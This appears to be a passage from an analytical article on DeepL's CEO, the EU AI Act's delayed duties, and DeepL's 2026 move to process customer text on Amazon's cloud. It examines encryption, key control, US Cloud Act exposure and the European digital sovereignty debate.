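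### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties for sensitive areas by 16 months, and many companies in Hacker and colleagues' study had wanted extra time. If the technical standards are ready when the duties begin, developers will know much better how to comply. That would partly answer Kutyłowski's complaint that the duties are neither understandable nor feasible.

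A delay does little to address his other objections. Developers of high-risk systems still face extensive duties, and hesitant customers must wait longer to see how authorities apply the law. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, had warned Hacker and colleagues that postponement would ease the pressure and lead to the same discussion a year later. The amendment also made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

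### "The first step is to build"

Atomico's interviewer also asked Kutyłowski about the ethical decisions that founders face. He replied that their biggest responsibility was to move fast and build companies. He said ethics was important but "the first step is to build", because Europe needed its own AI products before it could join the discussion.

A good argument for this is that people who develop AI learn what it can do and which safeguards work, and a government can question them more easily if they are based in its own country. If Europe only buys AI, it has to rely more on what foreign suppliers choose to tell it.

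But Europeans are already affected by the AI they buy, wherever it is made. A job applicant wrongly rejected by American software has the same complaint as one wrongly rejected by German software. Europe also did not need its own emotion-recognition industry to decide that employers should not use the technology on their staff.

Building first can also make ethical conclusions harder to act on. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that a new technology is easy to change while its harms are hard to foresee, but by the time they are obvious, people depend on it and changing it is expensive. Kutyłowski is right that early discussions are poorly informed, but he does not say how Europe would correct a harmful product once thousands of businesses rely on it.

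DeepL itself could not postpone ethics until its product was finished, because it had to decide how to handle racist texts while building the translator. In *Jaroslaw Kutylowski (DeepL) im Interview über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI)*, the presenter asked whether DeepL translates such texts. Kutyłowski said that it should translate exactly what the author wrote, since it makes existing texts accessible and does not create new ones. This is a reasonable ethical choice, and a court or a journalist translating hate speech would depend on it.

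He seems to recognise this for more autonomous systems. In the same June interview, he told Atomico that as AI begins to act without supervision, developers will need technical ways to limit it without restricting its abilities too much. To design those limits, they must first decide what the system should never do.

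## Trust, data security and DeepL's move to Amazon's cloud

Kutyłowski expects people to check AI's work less over time, which he thinks will make trust more important. In *Atomico Presents* he said that a person still supervises most uses of AI, but that in the coming years AI would be "going out there and doing things on its own". He sees this as an opportunity for Europe, where he thinks people look further ahead to the consequences of a technology. He cites DeepL's customers in healthcare and banking as evidence, and believes other European companies could build on the same strength.

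In an example Kutyłowski gave at re:publica, a law firm signs a translated contract without checking it. The firm relies on DeepL both to translate accurately and to keep outsiders from reading the contract. His remarks about autonomy mostly concern accuracy, but autonomous AI also makes privacy more important, because an agent can do little office work without access to a company's email and files.

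The same concern for accuracy leads him to think DeepL should translate even racist texts faithfully. In *Jaroslaw Kutylowski (DeepL) im Interview über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI)* he said there was "not much room for moderation" in translation, and that there shouldn't be. Faithful translation suits a court, but it also helps someone who wants to spread a racist pamphlet abroad. He argues that a translator creates no new text, but this defence is weaker for the pamphlet, because translation brings it new readers.

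In 2026, DeepL's customers were arguing about privacy. DeepL's page for governments, *Operate with authority on the global stage*, still advertised "wholly controlled servers" in January 2025. A year later, the company was preparing to run part of its service on Amazon's servers.

### What DeepL promises business customers

DeepL says on its help page that it processes text immediately and does not store it, unless the customer saves something such as a glossary. This leaves little for a hacker or an authority to collect afterwards. Uploaded files may be a partial exception, because DeepL's *Security and data residency whitepaper* lists a separate method of encrypting document translations among its protections for stored content. This suggests that DeepL stores these files at least briefly.

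DeepL also promises not to train its models on paying customers' text. The help page limits this to "models outside your account", so DeepL could still use a customer's text to adapt a model for that customer alone. The promise doesn't cover the free translator, so if an employee pastes a contract into it, the text isn't protected even if the employer has a paid subscription.

DeepL encrypts text in transit and in storage, but in practice a translation model cannot work on encrypted text, so a computer has to decrypt it first. Encryption therefore protects well against a tapped line or a stolen disk, but much less well against whoever controls the computer doing the translation.

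DeepL assures customers on the help page that it, not Amazon, controls the keys to their saved text. According to the whitepaper, DeepL keeps its European keys in its own data centres, but in other regions it keeps them on Amazon's systems, using its own key management software. Customers can also bring their own key. Once a customer withdraws this key, DeepL says in its announcement of the move, the data is "completely out of reach" of DeepL and its partners. But the key has to come from the customer's own Amazon account, even in Europe, so a European customer who distrusts Amazon may be better off leaving the keys with DeepL.

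DeepL's certificates include ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2, two widely used security standards, and a C5 Type 2 attestation. C5 is a catalogue of cloud security requirements from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. For a Type 2 attestation, independent auditors examine how a company's controls worked over a period of time. The announcement presents the C5 attestation without qualification, but the whitepaper limits it to "specific in-scope services and regions", including Amazon's Stockholm region. A buyer should check that the attestation covers the product it wants, and a supplier that passes a security audit is still subject to court orders.

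### The 2026 decision

DeepL applied its new infrastructure terms to new contracts and renewals from the beginning of 2026, according to heise's *DeepL: German translation service now relies on AWS* (Herbig, 2026). *DeepL launches on AWS Marketplace* (Milburn, 2026) reports that in February the company also began selling access to its translator through Amazon's online marketplace for business software. DeepL then emailed existing customers that from 20 May it would no longer process their data only on its own servers in Germany and Iceland.

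DeepL treated customers who did not object to the move as having agreed to it. Those who objected could stay on DeepL's own servers until their billing period ended or until 31 December 2026, whichever came first, and then had to accept Amazon's cloud or leave.

Under the new terms, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is a sub-processor, meaning that it handles personal data for DeepL, which in turn handles it for customers. AWS (2025) lists its own sub-processors, which include other Amazon companies and outside contractors, and promises 30 days' notice before it adds one. Which of them matter to a customer depends on the region and the services used.

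DeepL gave speed and scale as its main reasons. Live voice translation has to respond quickly anywhere in the world, and demand rises and falls as working hours move across time zones. Amazon can also keep data inside countries where DeepL has no servers. These are good reasons for using Amazon in Oregon and Tokyo, but they explain less well why DeepL should process a German customer's text on Amazon's computers in Stockholm when it already had data centres in Europe. The whitepaper's reasons for that are more ordinary: Amazon is good at running databases, and spreading translations across both companies' machines uses them efficiently.

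Customers can pay to keep their data in Europe. DeepL includes this option in its Enterprise plan and sells it as an add-on for some business plans, but only to customers who buy through its sales staff. For everyone else, DeepL reserves the right to process text in any of its regions. DeepL takes a more generous tone in the announcement, where it promises to work with customers who have "specific requirements" so that their data never leaves Europe.

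At a press event in April, Kutyłowski said DeepL was taking the necessary precautions to keep data within its "sovereign environment", according to *‘Europe is a digital colony’* (Leprince-Ringuet and Sraders, 2026), an article on the start-up news site Sifted. The phrase has no settled meaning. Digital sovereignty usually means the ability to run digital services without depending on foreign companies or being exposed to foreign law. The French and German governments set out a shared understanding of it only that June, in the *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026), which they describe as political guidance for future EU laws. The whitepaper supports Kutyłowski's claim if he meant that DeepL controls the software and the European keys, but DeepL's own risk assessment contradicts it if he meant that customers' text stays beyond the reach of American law.

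### A law firm translates a contract

Suppose a law firm in Munich uploads a confidential English contract for translation into German. The firm has a business subscription and has paid to keep its data in Europe.

1. The file leaves the lawyer's laptop encrypted and passes first through Cloudflare, an American company that filters out attacks. Cloudflare can see where the request comes from but cannot read the contract.
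2. DeepL's load balancers, the machines that distribute incoming work, decrypt the request. They encrypt it again before sending it on to other DeepL systems.
3. DeepL's software chooses a translation engine, taking account of the languages involved. The engine may run in DeepL's own data centre or on Amazon's computers in Stockholm, and the firm does not choose which. In both places the contract has to be readable in the computer's memory while the model translates it.
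4. DeepL encrypts the German version and returns it. If the lawyer saves any of the wording for reuse, DeepL stores it encrypted, with a second layer of encryption from Amazon's storage service.

In DeepL's data centre, the firm has to trust DeepL and its staff during the third step. In Stockholm it also has to trust Amazon, which owns the computer. Amazon uses a hardware system called Nitro to isolate a customer's programs from Amazon's own employees. DeepL's *Transfer Impact Assessment* (2026), its February analysis of the legal risks, describes remote access by Amazon staff as "technically infeasible" under this system. Nitro is a serious safeguard, but the firm must trust Amazon to have built it properly and to leave it in place.

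Without the European option, the contract could also go to Oregon or Tokyo.

| Where DeepL translates the contract | Who holds DeepL's keys to saved text | Whose law can reach the text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepL's own European data centres | DeepL | European law; American law if a US court has jurisdiction over DeepL |
| Amazon in Stockholm | DeepL, outside Amazon's cloud | European law; American law through Amazon |
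| Amazon in Oregon | DeepL, on Amazon's systems | American law directly; European law through DeepL |
| Amazon in Tokyo | DeepL, on Amazon's systems | Japanese law; American law through Amazon; European law through DeepL |

American law could reach DeepL even before the move, because the company has offices and customers in the United States, and an American court can claim jurisdiction over a foreign company that does enough business there. But American authorities seeking DeepL's data would have had to deal with a German company that kept it on its own machines, whereas now they can also go to Amazon.

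### What American authorities could obtain

The US Cloud Act of 2018 lets American authorities with a legal instrument such as a warrant demand data that a provider controls, even if the provider stores it abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act covers requests for national security purposes. DeepL lists both laws as remaining risks in its assessment, but considers these risks "substantially mitigated" by technical safeguards. DeepL marked the document confidential, but a Swiss law firm has published it.

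If an American prosecutor ordered Amazon to hand over wording the Munich firm had saved, Amazon could supply only encrypted text, because DeepL holds the European keys. The contract itself would be harder to obtain. DeepL says it processes text in memory for milliseconds, so Amazon would have to intercept it at that moment, on hardware designed to prevent this. The risk looks small for most commercial contracts, but a firm defending a client against American sanctions has more reason to worry, because the US government might make a special effort to read its documents.

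Amazon also promises to refer government requests to the customer first, to challenge those that are too broad or conflict with EU law, and to disclose as little as possible if it loses. These promises help, but an authority can forbid a company from telling its customer about a request, and Amazon may lose in court.

The legal basis for sending personal data to the United States is uncertain too. DeepL relies mainly on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, under which the European Commission accepts the protection that certified American companies provide. Herbig points out that the EU's highest court struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, and that a case about the current one was pending. If the court annulled the framework, DeepL would fall back on standard contract clauses, which bind Amazon but not the American government.

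Other parts of the assessment are less reassuring. It says the Amazon servers are in Frankfurt, while the whitepaper says they are in Stockholm. It also advises customers to train their staff not to enter health or other sensitive personal data. This is ordinary legal caution, but it fits poorly with Kutyłowski's use of healthcare customers as evidence of trust, since a hospital that followed the advice could translate documents such as staff newsletters but not patient files.

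### The argument over sovereignty and cost

One apparent customer, quoted by Leprince-Ringuet and Sraders, had chosen DeepL because it was a German company on German infrastructure under German law, and said "That reason no longer exists." Cristina Caffara, who chairs EuroStack, a campaign for independent European digital infrastructure, says DeepL is "on the wrong side of history" while companies across Europe move to European suppliers. She offers no figures for this trend, and according to the Sifted article, which EuroStack hosts a copy of on its website, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 70% of Europe's cloud market.

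Her legal argument is stronger. Caffara says American cloud companies "cannot ultimately escape the US Cloud Act", wherever they put their servers, so a hostile administration could use them against Europe. In March 2026, 25 European cloud companies made a similar complaint to the Commission about "sovereignty washing". They have a commercial interest because they sell the alternative, but they could cite a Microsoft executive who told the French Senate in 2025 that the company could not guarantee that American authorities would never receive its customers' data.

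Amazon replies that it can answer legal requests only where it has the technical ability, and that its European Sovereign Cloud prevents even its own employees from reaching customer data. It says the service is separate from its other regions, with no operational control from outside the EU. Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), a sponsored article by an Amazon technologist, also promotes the service's operational independence. But DeepL's documents name Stockholm and Frankfurt, which are ordinary Amazon regions, so Amazon's assurances about the Sovereign Cloud do not cover the Munich firm's contract.

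Critics doubt the Sovereign Cloud as well. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, who sits with Kutyłowski on the chancellor's Strategy Group, said on television in November 2026 that American providers now build sovereign services from which no data leaks. Beckedahl (2026), in *Souveränitäswashing erreicht die Bundesregierung*, objects that the Cloud Act also covers subsidiaries, and compares the "sovereign" label to "light" on cigarette packets, which the EU banned as misleading. He is right that a German subsidiary does not settle the legal question, but technical barriers could still limit what Amazon can hand over.

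Encryption doesn't protect against the other danger, that an American government might order a provider to cut off European customers. DeepL's mixed system is safer in that case than complete dependence on Amazon, because its own European servers would still be running. How well they could maintain the service would depend on how much of its work and how many of its databases DeepL had moved to Amazon by then.

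Defenders of the move talk mostly about cost. Richard Van Anholt, who co-founded a Dutch company that helps customers build AI on European infrastructure, says OVH in France and Hetzner in Germany are big enough for DeepL, but that using them takes more engineers and expertise. He asks, "who's going to pay for it?" His company sells help with this difficulty, so he has some interest in stressing it. Pierre-Carl Langlais of the French AI start-up Pleias, which runs mostly on European providers, also says there is too much friction for long-term growth.

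Benjamin Erhardt, a partner at the Munich venture capital firm UVC Partners, thinks customers choose the best product at the best price and treat sovereignty as a bonus. He says moving to Amazon's cloud may damage DeepL's "story" but is probably necessary, because the large general models DeepL competes with also run on competitive infrastructure. Paul Timmers, who researches digital sovereignty at KU Leuven, distrusts this kind of reasoning. Companies often say the market offers only American or Chinese technology, and he asks whether that is true and whether anyone can check. DeepL's announcement does not help answer these questions, because it contains no comparison with OVH, Hetzner or the cost of expanding its own data centres.

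Herbig mentions the messaging service Signal, which also uses Amazon and says it has no realistic alternative. But Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, and Amazon's computers never have to process the readable text. DeepL cannot offer the same protection, so its choice of provider matters more.

The effect on sales is hard to judge. BizHankook's *The 'Cloud Sovereignty' Debate Sparked by DeepL*, a Korean column available in machine translation, reports that a Portuguese software company left and that unnamed experts expected law firms to follow. Yet *Harvey taps DeepL to power legal-grade AI translation for global law firms*, a press release from August 2026, announced that Harvey, an American legal AI company, was using DeepL for more than a third of its volume. The move therefore did not put off every legal customer, though an American company has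 little reason to fear American jurisdiction.

DeepL has since conceded part of the critics' case. By December 2026 its homepage was promoting a blog post, "Building for Europe's sovereignty needs", about DeepL for Sovereign Markets. DeepL describes this service as "hosted and operated entirely in the EU under EU jurisdiction" and meant for organisations that "need more than data residency". A careful buyer would still ask who owns the computers, because an American company's European subsidiary could describe its service in much the same way.

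New EU rules may make such a product necessary. According to BizHankook, the cloud bill the Commission proposed in June 2026 would rate services on four levels of sovereignty and reserve sensitive public work for the top two, which require European ownership and control. Ströbele Romero (2026) finds in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* that the plans do not entirely exclude American companies.

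### European models on American computers

At re:publica, nine months before DeepL's risk assessment for Amazon, Kutyłowski said that DeepL needed to "hold at bay" Microsoft, Google and Amazon. He was explaining why DeepL does not publish its models, a policy the Amazon agreement does not change. DeepL still develops the models and runs them in an environment it controls, so the move is consistent with his remark to Politico that "we need our own models".

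The move to Amazon's cloud fits less well with the wish for a complete European value chain that Constantin also reported. Computing is part of that chain, and DeepL now pays an American company for it. The move also weakens Kutyłowski's claim that Europeans earn trust by thinking about consequences, because DeepL made worldwide processing the default and charges many European customers to avoid it. It could have kept their text in Europe unless they chose otherwise.

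But the move also supports his account of the pressure on European companies. When the Commission presented its plans in June, the *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen on the tech sovereignty package* put the share of Europe's digital products, services and infrastructure that depends on non-EU providers at over 80%. DeepL turned to Amazon even though it had its own data centres, hundreds of millions of dollars from investors and a reputation built partly on privacy, and smaller companies will find it harder to stay independent.

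A ministry that favoured European AI providers, as the open letter Kutyłowski signed in November asks, might have to accept a higher price or a weaker product for independence. DeepL did not make that trade-off when it chose its own cloud supplier. The signatories could reply that European suppliers will stay weaker until large customers buy from them, but that argument applies to DeepL as a cloud customer as much as to a ministry buying translation software.
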